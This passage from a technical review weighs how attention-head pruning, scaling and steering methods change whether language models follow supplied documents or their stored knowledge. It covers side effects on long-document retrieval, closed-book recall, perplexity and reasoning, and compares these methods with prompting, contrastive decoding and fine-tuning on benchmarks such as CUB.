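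This is direct evidence that amplification can help, but it uses a label that no operator would have. Focus directions remove the need for the label. Zhu and colleagues trained two vectors for each head, $d_Q$ and $d_K$, to maximise its attention to the relevant document on training examples. At run time they add both vectors, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the queries and keys whose match determines the attention weights:

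$$\text{attention score} = \frac{(q + \alpha d_Q)\cdot(k + \alpha d_K)}{\sqrt{F}},$$

where $F$ is the length of the vectors.

The best setting, $\alpha = 0.3$ on twenty heads, raised accuracy from 59.4 to 67.1 per cent. That is less than a quarter of the gain with labels, and it is probably a little too high because the setting was the best of many tried on the test questions. At $\alpha = 1$, accuracy fell to 45.8 per cent because the heads also attended more to irrelevant documents. Most of the extra attention came from the opening tokens of the prompt, where heads tend to put attention that isn't needed elsewhere, so the irrelevant documents didn't lose any.

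To look for side effects, Zhu and colleagues ran five models of 3B to 8B parameters on HELMET, a benchmark of long-document tasks. They report that a positive or negative direction improved 34 of 48 task categories at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. But they tried four settings for each model, combining two head counts with both signs. If each setting were equally likely to help or hurt, independently of the others, at least one would help 94 per cent of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that focus directions transfer to other tasks. They also left out every task that needs a model to grade the output, which probably removed most of the free-form writing.

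DySCO, the method of Ye and colleagues, updates its choice of relevant text at every token the model writes:

1. Run the prompt and the output so far through the lower and middle layers, and average the attention of a few retrieval heads to get a relevance score for each earlier token. Blend this with the scores from the previous step.
2. Select the smallest set of tokens that holds 95 or 97.5 per cent of the total relevance, up to a fixed limit.
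3. Run the full model with extra attention on those tokens in all heads, and choose the next token.

The third step adds $\log \beta$ to the selected tokens' attention scores before the softmax. If a head gave those tokens a combined weight $m$, the new weight is

$$m' = \frac{\beta m}{\beta m + 1 - m}.$$

Ye and colleagues used $\beta$ = 2 or 2.5. With $\beta = 2$, a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.46. This is a much smaller change than in the reweighting studies discussed earlier, which used factors of 5 to 50.

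Ye and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4B, 8B and 32B parameters and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Their transfer test is stricter than those for PH3 or JuICE. They took the retrieval heads from Natural Questions, set $\beta$ and the selection limits on MRCR, a synthetic task of finding and reproducing one conversation among many similar ones, and left everything unchanged for the other tasks. On 128,000-token inputs, Qwen3-8B gained 3.5 points on both MRCR and a task of checking claims about whole books. Its gain on LongBench v2, a set of hard questions about long documents, is 6.7 points in the main text but 6.1 in a later table, where the score rises from 28.6 to 34.7 per cent. They used only 264 LongBench v2 questions across all lengths, so the gain is at most about 16 more correct answers.

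Comparisons with simpler versions of DySCO on Qwen3-8B help to show whether one fixed choice of tokens is enough for a long output.

| Version | LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens | Route finding, 16,000 tokens | Multiple choice, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 43.4 | 19 | 61 |
| DySCO | 51.2 | 33 | 66 |
| Tokens chosen once and kept | 47.5 | 23 | 64 |
| Tokens chosen by random heads | 47.0 | 20 | 63 |

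Choosing the tokens once kept 3 of the 5 points gained on multiple-choice questions, which the model answers directly, but only 4 of the 14 points gained on routes, where each step needs a different line of the prompt. This fits the idea that an edit tuned for one word may not suit the next sentence. Editing random heads produced almost half of the gain on LongBench v2, so part of the benefit there doesn't depend on choosing the right heads.

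The side effects were mostly small. Qwen3-32B fell from 79 to 77 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, and Qwen3-8B lost a little on LongBench v2 when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Speed dropped more, from 6.1 to 3.6 output tokens per second with a 100,000-token input. Most of these tests score a short final answer, even when the model writes thousands of tokens to reach it. MRCR scores a long output, but the model is supposed to copy that text exactly. Neither kind of test measures whether an explanatory paragraph is faithful to its sources.

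### Damage that grows with the document

An intervention can also weaken a model's ability to find information, and a short prompt may not reveal it. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state to produce some behaviour. In the version they concentrate on, the vector $r$ goes into each head's queries with strength $\lambda$. The attention score of token $j$, whose key is $k_j$, then changes by

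$$\delta_j = \frac{\lambda\, r \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. If $\delta_j$ were the same for every token, the softmax would cancel it and nothing would change. In practice it differs between tokens, and Luo and colleagues found that steering often moves attention from the few tokens a head relies on to the many it normally ignores.

In the paper that introduces SKOP, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was steered to put its responses in quotation marks, then asked to retrieve a value hidden in a long filler text. SKOP removes the parts of the steering vector that most strongly move attention away from important tokens, in the 20% of heads most at risk.

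| Retrieval accuracy (%) | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Steering the queries | 99.5 | 89.1 | 81.7 | 72.6 |
| Steering the whole attention input | 98.3 | 79.9 | 68.2 | 55.7 |
| SKOP | 99.8 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 88.2 |

Query steering lowered scores by half a point at 1,000 tokens and by 25 points at 16,000. The same edit can do more damage in a longer document because the relevant token shares attention with more irrelevant ones. Suppose a head gives one relevant token a weight of $a/(a+N)$, where $N$ is the number of equally irrelevant tokens and $a$ measures how strongly the relevant one stands out. If an edit cuts $a$ from 10,000 to 1,000, the weight falls from 0.99 to 0.91 with 100 irrelevant tokens, but from 0.91 to 0.50 with 1,000.

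Even on a short prompt, an edit made for an unrelated purpose can cause a failure of context faithfulness. A model steered with a vector that encourages power-seeking responded to a maths problem by claiming that "the cost of the pizza is not provided", although the prompt stated the price.

Pruning a head or scaling its output doesn't change that head's own attention weights, but it can still shift attention in later layers. Whether the shift is large enough to matter is unknown, and the size of the loss in one steering experiment on one model is little evidence either way. SKOP's correction assumes that only the queries change, so it doesn't apply directly to these methods. Edits to the hidden state change queries, keys and values together, and Luo and colleagues leave such edits to future work.

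The steering test is easy to adapt to head pruning. Researchers could prune the heads chosen using one-sentence conflicts, hide a fact in documents of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, and compare retrieval with the unmodified model at each length. The steering test showed almost no damage in its shortest documents, and most conflicts used to evaluate head pruning are even shorter, at a sentence or a paragraph.

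## Losses in closed-book accuracy, fluency and other abilities

An operator who prunes heads so that a model follows documents may leave them pruned for every request, including questions that come without a document, which the model must answer from memory. A head that raises Warsaw's logit when the prompt contains the false statement that London is the capital of Poland probably also raises it when a user just asks for the capital of Poland. Changing that head could therefore make the model wrong on a question it used to answer correctly.

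How much a model forgets when a memory head is suppressed depends on the rest of the model. Suppose that, with no supplied text, Warsaw's logit is 3 above that of Kraków, the runner-up, and one memory head contributes 2 of those 3. Pruning the head still leaves Warsaw ahead by 1. Scaling the head by −0.7, as Yu and colleagues did in Pythia-1.4b, changes its contribution from +2 to −1.4, and Kraków wins by 0.4. On an obscure fact, the correct answer might lead by only 1, and pruning a head that contributes 2 would be enough to lose it. Closed-book accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly with no supplied text, measures this loss directly.

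The original papers give little information about these losses. Jin and colleagues write in their ethics statement that the effect of pruning on a model's original capabilities "remains unexplored". They add that the pruned heads may have other functions, such as helping the model track relations across a long text. Yu and colleagues saw no substantial change in the quality of the generated text, in what they call a limited setting. Their models wrote one sentence about a capital city, and a fluent "The capital of Poland is London" is no evidence that the model could still name Warsaw if the false statement were removed from the prompt.

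Jin and colleagues kept only questions about facts that each model knows, so closed-book accuracy on those questions is 100 per cent by construction before pruning. They could have measured the loss in closed-book accuracy by asking the same questions again with the heads pruned.

### PH3 and JuICE on prompts without a conflict

Li and colleagues ran such a test, using unfinished sentences like "The name of the capital city of France is". The table gives each model's average accuracy over the six relations they tested. PH3 here is the version that used 200 examples to select attention heads.

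| Model | Unmodified (%) | PH3 (%) | JuICE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 78.1 | 61.2 | 79.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 82.5 | 80.6 | 82.2 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 78.7 | 80.7 | 84.5 |
| OLMo-7B | 77.0 | 76.2 | 77.2 |
| Phi-2 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 59.8 | 58.5 | 69.6 |

PH3 lowered Gemma-2b's score by 17 points and no other model's by more than 2. Phi-2's score didn't change, but this is weak evidence in PH3's favor because PH3 also barely changed that model's answers to questions involving knowledge conflicts.

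Accuracy by relation shows where the losses fell. The averages over the six models are calculated from the reported scores.

| Relation | Six models: unmodified | PH3 | JuICE | Gemma-2b: unmodified | PH3 | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Capital | 93.0 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 94.1 | 84.3 | 94.1 |
| Official Language | 95.5 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 96.9 | 90.7 | 93.2 |
| Athlete Sport | 83.8 | 83.4 | 84.9 | 93.4 | 86.6 | 96.3 |
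| Company Headquarter | 63.3 | 58.3 | 63.1 | 64.2 | 44.3 | 65.8 |
| Book Author | 56.8 | 52.9 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 33.3 | 79.8 |
| Company Founder | 46.2 | 41.2 | 46.5 | 47.0 | 28.1 | 45.4 |

Li and colleagues selected the attention heads using the capitals relation. Gemma-2b lost 10 points on capitals but 40 on book authors, so a check for side effects on capitals alone would have missed most of the damage.

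JuICE raises average accuracy on prompts with no conflict from 73.1 to 75.9 per cent, and Li and colleagues conclude that it makes models more factual on these prompts. But nearly all of the gain comes from the book-author relation in two models. On that relation, LLaMA3-8B went from 55.6 to 86.5 per cent and StableLM2-1.6B from 6.3 to 56.2 per cent. The average over the other five relations rises from 76.3 to 76.6 per cent.

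With PH3, StableLM2-1.6B named the true author 70.5 per cent of the time when the prompt contained a false one, and 5.1 per cent of the time when it contained none. Scaling heads adds no facts to the parameters, so the model must already have learned authors it failed to name, despite its closed-book score of 6.3 per cent. The false sentence probably helped by showing the model that a person's name should come next. A closed-book score on an unfinished sentence therefore depends on the prompt's wording as well as on what the model has stored.

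JuICE lost most of its benefit when the wordings were chosen at random. Average accuracy fell by 0.8 points in Gemma-2b and rose by 2.7 points in LLaMA2-7B and 0.3 points in LLaMA3-8B. Gemma-2b's accuracy on capitals fell from 94.6 to 85.9 per cent.

JuICE also had an advantage in this test, because prompts without false text are one of the three kinds of prompt it uses to select heads. The scaling factors that Li and colleagues tried include zero, which switches the edit off, whereas every setting they tried for PH3 prunes at least one head. They don't say whether they set the factors separately for prompts with no conflict. If they did, JuICE could hardly have done much worse than the unedited model.

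All of these runs steer towards memory, so they don't measure the losses from steering towards context. PH3 removed heads that favour the supplied answer, which a question with no supplied text shouldn't need, and Gemma-2b still lost 17 points. Steering towards context removes heads that favour the memorised answer, so a larger loss wouldn't be surprising, though these runs can't predict its size because the two directions change different heads. Li and colleagues tested steering towards context only with the text supplied.

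### Evidence from steering towards the text

As described earlier, applying PH3 in that direction made Qwen2.5-7B stop giving most of its answers from memory when the text was irrelevant, but the model could have been copying a wrong name from the text without any loss of recall. Studies of other kinds of intervention come a little closer to distinguishing copying from lost recall.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, changed features instead of heads. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a hidden state as a combination of many features, few of which are active at once (131,000 per layer in their models). To steer, they add the direction $d_i$ of a chosen feature to the hidden state $h$ at the last token of the prompt:

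$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_i.$$

Zhang and colleagues changed only eight features in Gemma-2-9B, picked because many other useful features activate them. Earlier methods change fifty or more in a single layer, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the extra features add noise and damage other behaviour. They checked for side effects on examples without a conflict that the model already answered faithfully, and report that the effects were relatively small.

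That check can detect general damage but probably not lost recall, because a model that can no longer recall a fact can still take the correct answer from a passage that contains it. Testing the model without the passage, with the steering still on, would settle whether recall was lost.

A closed-book test can detect large losses. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to read evidence while storing as few facts as possible. It reports that a 3B-parameter LLaMA model trained this way answered 3.8 per cent of the questions in LAMA, a set of factual completions, compared with 40.3 per cent for its ordinary counterpart. The training was meant to cause this loss, which an operator might accept in a model that only reads documents but wouldn't accept in a general assistant.

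Pruning heads may do less harm to other abilities because recall and reading seem to rely on mostly different heads. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) ranked heads by how much information about the task they carry, once on datasets that require reading and once on datasets that require stored facts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two lists of the top 4 per cent of heads shared 7.7 per cent of their members, and the lists of the top 10 per cent shared 21.2 per cent. Random lists would share about 4 and 10 per cent. If recall and reading do use mostly different heads, pruning the recall heads would mostly spare reading but would still lower closed-book accuracy.

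### Why stable perplexity doesn't show that knowledge is intact

Researchers often check for general damage with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of $N$ tokens, where the model gives the token $x_i$ that actually comes next a probability $p(x_i)$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i)\Big).$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

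Perplexity depends on the average loss over all tokens, so it can hide damage to a few of them. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on a recalled fact, and an edit cuts the probability of each of those tokens from 0.5 to 0.05. The average loss rises by $\log(10)/100$, or 0.023, and a perplexity of 10 becomes 10.23. Slightly better prediction of commas and prepositions would cancel this increase, even though the model had become much less likely to state the facts.

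Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, found something like this with sequences that models reproduce word for word from their training data. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given its first $k$ tokens, produced the next $k$ exactly. To choose heads, they gave each one a gate that is either open or closed and trained the gates to minimise

$$\max(0,\; L_{\text{pruned}} - L_{\text{original}}) + \lambda \sum_h g_h.$$

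The first term penalises a rise in the prediction loss $L$ on benchmark text. The second rewards closing gates, where $g_h$ measures how strongly head $h$'s gate tends towards open. Heads whose gates end up closed are redundant for that benchmark. The table shows results for heads chosen on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The final score was computed on separate articles or passages.

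| Model | Heads pruned | Perplexity, before and after | Perplexity, same number of random heads | Memorised sequences ($k$ = 32), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200 | 10.08 → 9.16 | 146.82 | 5,540 → 473 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 7.56 → 7.32 | 18.30 | 20,000 → 2,875 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 6.90 → 6.73 | 17.20 | 20,000 → 3,500 |

A repeat of the experiment used heads chosen on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Across both benchmarks, three models and three values of $k$, reproduction of memorised text fell by 44 to 94 per cent, while scores on the benchmark used to choose the heads improved or got only slightly worse. Perplexity reveals severe damage, as the random heads show, but it didn't reveal this loss of memorised text.

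The models' confidence explains part of the difference. In Pythia-2.8B, pruning reduced the gap between the top two tokens' logits from 8.79 to 3.60 on memorised sequences, but only from 2.01 to 1.86 on other text. Most of WikiText is presumably more like the other text, so its perplexity reflects very little of the drop in confidence on memorised sequences.

Perplexity may have improved simply because pruning fitted the models to Wikipedia's style, since the gates came from text of the same kind as the test. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro don't report how pruning the heads chosen on one benchmark affects results on the other. The random-pruning control also appears to contain an error, because GPT-2 XL's three memorisation counts are identical for the two benchmarks although the number of pruned heads differs (729 and 558).

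This is only indirect evidence about head interventions on knowledge conflicts. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro pruned between 24 and 61 per cent of the heads, far more than PH3 usually does, and chose them for redundancy rather than for their effect on facts. They list factual recall among the abilities they didn't test. Exact reproduction is also very sensitive to small errors. A model that gets each token right 95 per cent of the time, independently, completes only 19 per cent of 32-token sequences. Much of the drop could come from small disturbances that would leave "Warsaw" as the top answer. Still, the result shows that stable perplexity doesn't guarantee intact memory.

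### Repetition, general benchmarks and reasoning

Perplexity also misses some failures of fluency. To compute it, the model reads text that a person wrote, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. A repetition rate fills this gap by measuring how much of the model's own output consists of repeated phrases:

$$\text{repetition}_n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-token phrases}}{\text{number of all } n\text{-token phrases}}.$$

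If each word is one token, "London London London London" has three two-token phrases, two of which repeat the first, so it scores 0.67. An edit that strengthens copying could plausibly cause such loops. The perplexity of the output itself wouldn't reveal them, because a repeated word is easy to predict.

Both measures are most useful when taken over a range of intervention strengths. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) steers models from recall to copying and back, and plots perplexity beside answer accuracy for four strengths at each layer. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which steers models towards formal reasoning, found that perplexity rose by more than 10 per cent only at strengths of 0.8 and above. Similar measurements for head scaling would show whether the large factors used in some experiments work only once the text has started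 to break down.

General benchmarks can reveal the loss of particular abilities. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses a good range of benchmarks to test a method that trains models with the help of retrieval heads. They cover conversation (MT-Bench), expert science questions (GPQA-Diamond), mathematics (MATH-500), programming (HumanEval) and broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro). Most scores stayed level or rose. However, multiple-choice knowledge tests are a weak substitute for closed-book questions because the correct answer is in the prompt, so a model that can no longer produce "Warsaw" may still recognise it in a list.

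The measured loss also depends on how the benchmark presents the task, and tests without worked examples or with familiar labels can understate it. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) disabled 3 per cent of the heads in Llama-3-8B, selected because they continue repeated patterns. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, fell by 2.1 points when the prompt had no worked examples and by 9.7 when it had ten. On a sentiment task with ten examples, accuracy fell by 0.9 points with ordinary labels and by 23.5 with labels unrelated to sentiment, which forced the model to learn them from the prompt. Disabling random heads instead lowered accuracy by 1.5 points in that last test.

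The effect on reasoning also depends on the answer format. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) reports that masking retrieval heads barely affected performance on MMLU, MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts) or GSM8K (school mathematics) when the model gave only an answer, but substantially reduced it when the model wrote out its reasoning first. This is probably because a model that reasons in writing has to keep referring back to the question and its own earlier steps.

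*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gives two examples of failures in Qwen2.5 7B after 25 heads that help carry retrieved content into the output language were masked. A benchmark would count both as failures of mathematics, but in one the model correctly judged the first of two statements false and the second true, then couldn't combine the judgements into an answer. In the other, it correctly calculated −9 but failed to find the matching option.

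Closed-book recall may survive the loss of retrieval heads better than reasoning does. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) pruned such heads and then tested simple arithmetic and recall of which country a city is in. Accuracy stayed near its starting level while retrieval from the prompt collapsed. In *DeCoRe* (2024), however, masking 100 retrieval heads in Llama3-8B-Instruct lowered its closed-book score on MuSiQue from 7.41 to 5.63. MuSiQue questions need several steps, which may explain the difference, but a starting score of 7.41 leaves little room to measure a decline. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) has the same limitation in tests where the unmodified models scored only 13 to 29 per cent.

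These studies pruned heads that read the prompt, which PH3 is meant to keep when it steers towards context, but their designs would transfer easily to memory heads. They also show why a comparison with random heads is essential. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), masking random heads lowered a model's score on questions about long documents from 48.2 to 32.2 per cent, and masking retrieval heads lowered it to 5.7. Without the comparison, one would attribute the whole loss to the function of the retrieval heads.

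### Switching the intervention on only when it is needed

Most of these losses are arguably avoidable, since an operator can switch the edit off for any request. The simplest rule is to apply the edit only when the prompt contains a document. The unmodified model would then answer closed-book questions, with no extra computation.

This addresses the closed-book problem well, but models also need their memory for many prompts that include a document. The document may be irrelevant or answer only half of the question. For example, a model asked whether the city named in a contract is its country's capital has to read the city from the text and recall the capital. Li and colleagues leave partly irrelevant text to future work.

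A finer rule would switch the edit on only when the text and the model's memory disagree. That needs a detector, and its errors have a price. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 requests contain a conflict, and that the edit corrects 40 per cent of the conflicts it acts on but spoils 17 per cent of the other answers it acts on. (The numbers are invented, though 17 points is what Gemma-2b lost under PH3.)

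| Rule | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | 200 | 1,615 |
| Detector with 90% of conflicts found, 10% false alarms | 180 | about 162 |
| Detector with 90% of conflicts found, 2% false alarms | 180 | about 32 |

Conflicts are rare in this example, so false alarms matter much more than missed conflicts. With 10 per cent false alarms, the edit's benefit barely offsets its harm, and above about 11 per cent the harm is greater.

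Existing detectors address a slightly different problem. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) trains a simple classifier on 100 examples to judge, from the attention of ten heads, how far the model is using its context. It then adjusts the token probabilities accordingly. In all seven test datasets the supplied text contains the correct answer, so the tests can't measure what happens when the detector pushes a model towards text it should ignore. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) uses a rule at every step of the answer to judge whether the model needs to retrieve something, and hides the document when it doesn't. The same kind of rule could switch head edits on and off, but the model reuses keys and values that it computed for earlier tokens. If it computed them with heads pruned, switching the edit off wouldn't undo their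 effect on the rest of the answer.

Even a perfect conflict detector couldn't distinguish a planted falsehood from a correct update, because both contradict the model's memory. Either would trigger an edit that makes the model follow the text.

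## Comparison with prompting, decoding and fine-tuning

An operator who wants a model to follow its documents can say so in the prompt. This takes almost no effort and works even when the operator can't access the model's internals. Contrastive decoding changes how each token is chosen without changing the model, while fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. An attention-head intervention is worth using only if it does something these methods can't, or does the same thing with less damage.

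### PH3 against one sentence of instruction

Jin and colleagues compared PH3 with a fixed instruction: "Please answer the question based on the given context, ignoring your internal memory." They also ran context-aware decoding (CAD), a form of contrastive decoding by Shi and colleagues. CAD computes the next token's logits with and without the supplied text and exaggerates the difference:

$$z = (1+\alpha)\, z_{\text{text}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{no text}}.$$

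In an invented example, the false statement about Poland raises London's logit from −2 to 2 and lowers Warsaw's from 4 to 3, so Warsaw still leads. With $\alpha = 0.5$, London gets $1.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 2 = 4$ and Warsaw gets $1.5 \times 3 - 0.5 \times 4 = 2.5$, so London wins. If an irrelevant sentence about Denmark had raised Copenhagen's logit by as much as London's, Copenhagen would get the same boost from this calculation.

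The table shows context answers in per cent, averaged over the eight models. The averages are calculated from the reported scores.

| Dataset | Unmodified | Instruction | CAD | PH3 | PH3 with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Capital | 50.3 | 85.3 | 77.7 | 88.8 | 98.4 |
| World Capital D | 39.6 | 54.2 | 59.8 | 69.2 | 80.6 |
| Country | 62.5 | 82.0 | 89.3 | 87.6 | 95.6 |
| Official Language | 72.7 | 84.9 | 89.4 | 86.7 | 93.5 |
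| Continent | 71.5 | 85.9 | 86.1 | 79.5 | 92.8 |

PH3's headline gain of 38.5 points, measured on the dataset used to choose the heads, is therefore only 3.5 points more than a one-sentence instruction achieves. PH3 does better than the instruction by 15 points on documents and worse by 6 on continents. It does better in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. CAD has a higher average than PH3 on three of the five datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that PH3 "significantly outperforms" the alternatives. However, CAD produces more outputs that give neither answer, about 13 per cent on World Capital compared with 3 per cent for PH3.

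Much of PH3's lead over the instruction comes from LLaMA2-7B. The instruction lowered that model's context use on three of the five datasets, and on the documents only 2.2 per cent of its answers followed the context. Without LLaMA2-7B, the instruction averages 81.2 per cent context answers over all five datasets and PH3 averages 80.8. On the documents alone, leaving out both LLaMA2 models shrinks the gap from 15 points to 0.2.

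The instruction is also a strange baseline for these models. Jin and colleagues also tried the opposite instruction, to use memory and ignore the context, and on World Capital it *raised* context answers from 50.3 to 76.9 per cent. That is about three quarters of the gain from the original instruction. GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, OPT and Pythia had no training in following instructions, and the LLaMA2 models were presumably base versions as well. Any extra sentence may have shifted their answers, as unrelated prose about plant cells did in the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues.

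This weakens the comparison in both directions. If a prompt works for the wrong reason, its result is little evidence of what a clear request does for a model that understands it. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, all five recent models followed the document every time when told to use nothing else. But in the older models, PH3 has one clear advantage over prompting, in steering towards memory. It raised memory answers on World Capital to 93.7 per cent, while the instruction lowered them from 49.7 to 20.8.

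The last column of the table is the best argument for pruning. PH3 with the instruction averages 92.2 per cent over the five datasets, against 82.3 for PH3 alone and 78.4 for the instruction alone. On the documents, Pythia-6.9B gave the context answer 44.8 per cent of the time with the instruction, 30.0 with PH3 and 60.4 with both. These gains from combining the two methods suggest that they don't fix exactly the same failures.

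However, the two methods were not tuned equally. Jin and colleagues chose PH3's pruning rate on development data but used a single fixed instruction for prompting. A benchmark with both methods tuned could show whether a better prompt would have closed the gap.

### Where the gain on Natural Questions comes from

Jin and colleagues report that PH3 raises recall on Natural Questions by an average of 6.2 points. They tested three models on 1,000 questions.

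| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | OPT-2.7B | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 45.6 | 54.8 | 51.4 | |
| Instruction | 47.6 | 57.4 | 54.1 | 2.4 |
| CAD | 44.5 | 55.0 | 50.2 | −0.7 |
| PH3, 1% of heads | 47.1 | 57.5 | 53.5 | 2.1 |
| PH3, 3% of heads | 52.2 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 4.8 |
| PH3, 5% of heads | 49.4 | 56.3 | 54.0 | 2.6 |
| PH3 with instruction | 54.0 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 6.2 |

The 6.2-point gain is from the last row, so it includes the effect of the instruction. PH3 alone gains 4.8 points at its best setting. Adding PH3 to the instruction gains 3.7 points over the instruction alone, which is the relevant comparison for someone who already has a prompt.

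PH3's lead over the sentence depends on how many heads are pruned. At 1 or 5 per cent, PH3 is about as good as the sentence. At 3 per cent, it leads by 4.6 points in GPT-2 XL but only 1.2 in GPT-J, or 12 questions out of 1,000. This is still more encouraging than the result for CAD, which did almost nothing here despite its large gains on the artificial conflicts.

### How CUB compares seven methods

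Hagström and colleagues designed CUB to put such methods on the same footing. It covers 11 models and three datasets: CounterFact, Natural Questions and DRUID, which asks whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Each dataset contains relevant text that agrees with the correct answer, conflicting text and irrelevant text. The benchmark counts seven methods, treating the two directions of PH3 separately:

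- **Prompting** picks the best of 11 or 12 prompts for each model and dataset. People wrote about half of them and chatbots wrote the rest.
- **Fine-tuning** trains small added matrices on questions paired with relevant, irrelevant, false or missing text. When the text is irrelevant, the training target is the answer the model gave from memory.
- **Multi-agent** prompting asks the model whether the text is relevant, has it check its own answer against the text, and lets it revise.
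- **PH3 towards context** and **PH3 towards memory** prune heads as described earlier.
- **COIECD** (contextual information-entropy constraint decoding) is a contrastive method that tries to detect a conflict first and intervene only then.
- **ACD** (adaptive contrastive decoding) mixes the predictions with and without the text, using their uncertainty to set the weights. Its purpose is to resist irrelevant text.

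"Irrelevant" and "conflicting" mean different things in the three datasets. In CounterFact, an irrelevant text is a random fact about something else. In Natural Questions, it is the paragraph that a ranking model rates most relevant among those before the answer on the same Wikipedia page, so it is usually related to the question but doesn't answer it. Conflicting passages in Natural Questions replace the true answer with a substitute generated by a language model, and about 90 per cent of the 200 checked by hand were adequate. The texts average 46 characters in CounterFact, 700 in DRUID and 1,810 in Natural Questions.

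Conflicts in DRUID occur naturally, but most aren't contradictions. In about 84 per cent of them, the evidence isn't enough to judge the claim, and the model should answer "None". For example, the claim that the HPV vaccine increases the risk of cervical cancer is paired with a "conflicting" article about how soon vaccination might eliminate the disease. A model that answers "False" scores zero, even though the claim is false.

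Every method that needed tuning could use 198 examples from each dataset, except COIECD, which took its settings from Natural Questions. PH3 therefore used heads chosen separately for each dataset. This is a much easier test than applying one list of heads from CounterFact to the other two datasets, and a failure here can't be explained by an unsuitable choice of heads based only on capitals.

### Results by kind of text

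Hagström and colleagues ran PH3 on six models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5B and 7B parameters. The table, calculated from the reported scores for these models, gives their average score when unmodified and how many points each method added or removed. It leaves out the multi-agent method because that method needs instruction-tuned models. As before, a model scores higher when it follows conflicting text and when it keeps its memory answer if the text is irrelevant.

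| Method | CounterFact, conflicting | CounterFact, irrelevant | Natural Questions, conflicting | Natural Questions, irrelevant | DRUID, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 49.9 | 83.7 | 52.7 | 22.8 | 29.9 |
| PH3 towards context | +35.2 | −33.7 | −0.8 | −1.4 | +8.5 |
| PH3 towards memory | −19.1 | +0.4 | −9.3 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Prompting | +47.4 | −10.0 | +2.6 | +2.5 | −3.7 |
| Fine-tuning | +25.3 | +0.7 | +0.8 | +7.0 | −19.6 |
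| COIECD | −9.0 | −0.6 | −1.0 | +2.7 | −0.1 |
| ACD | −34.5 | +9.7 | −4.3 | +16.9 | −2.7 |

On CounterFact, PH3 towards context raises scores on conflicts but lowers them nearly as much on irrelevant text. Prompting produces a larger gain with a smaller loss. Only prompting pushes models to near-perfect scores on these conflicts, although Hagström and colleagues write that PH3 and fine-tuning do so too. PH3 reached 42.5 per cent in the instruction-tuned 1.5B model, and fine-tuning reached 47.4 per cent in the 7B base model.

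They attribute the large gains to the poor quality of the ordinary CounterFact prompt. For base models, it contains only the fact and the unfinished sentence, while the prompts for Natural Questions and DRUID also include instructions and worked examples. With a good prompt, the six models averaged 97.3 per cent on the CounterFact conflicts, so pruning could add almost nothing. Testing PH3 only against the bare prompt would therefore credit it with a gain that a better prompt would also produce.

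#### Natural Questions

PH3's scores fell on the conflicting Natural Questions passages in five of the six models, although the paper's text describes it as consistently better on conflicts. The unmodified models followed only 52.7 per cent of these passages, so a ceiling effect can't explain the drop.

The accuracy scores suggest a better reason. On the same passages, the models gave the true answer about 13 per cent of the time, so roughly a third of their answers matched neither the passage nor the truth. Some of those must come from wrong memories, because nobody filtered these questions for facts the models know. Others probably come from failing to find the answer in a long paragraph. Pruning a head that recalls stored facts can't fix those failures and might make them more likely.

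The heads chosen in tuning support the same conclusion. For CounterFact, all six settings for steering towards context pruned heads that PH3 had identified as memory heads. For Natural Questions and DRUID, seven of the twelve such settings pruned heads it had identified as context heads. In the instruction-tuned 1.5B model, tuning chose the same single head, 19.1, to favour memory on CounterFact and context on Natural Questions. The tuning maximised the average score over all three kinds of text, so it may just have picked whatever did least harm. In any case, the roles PH3 assigned to heads were of little use in choosing what to prune for realistic passages.

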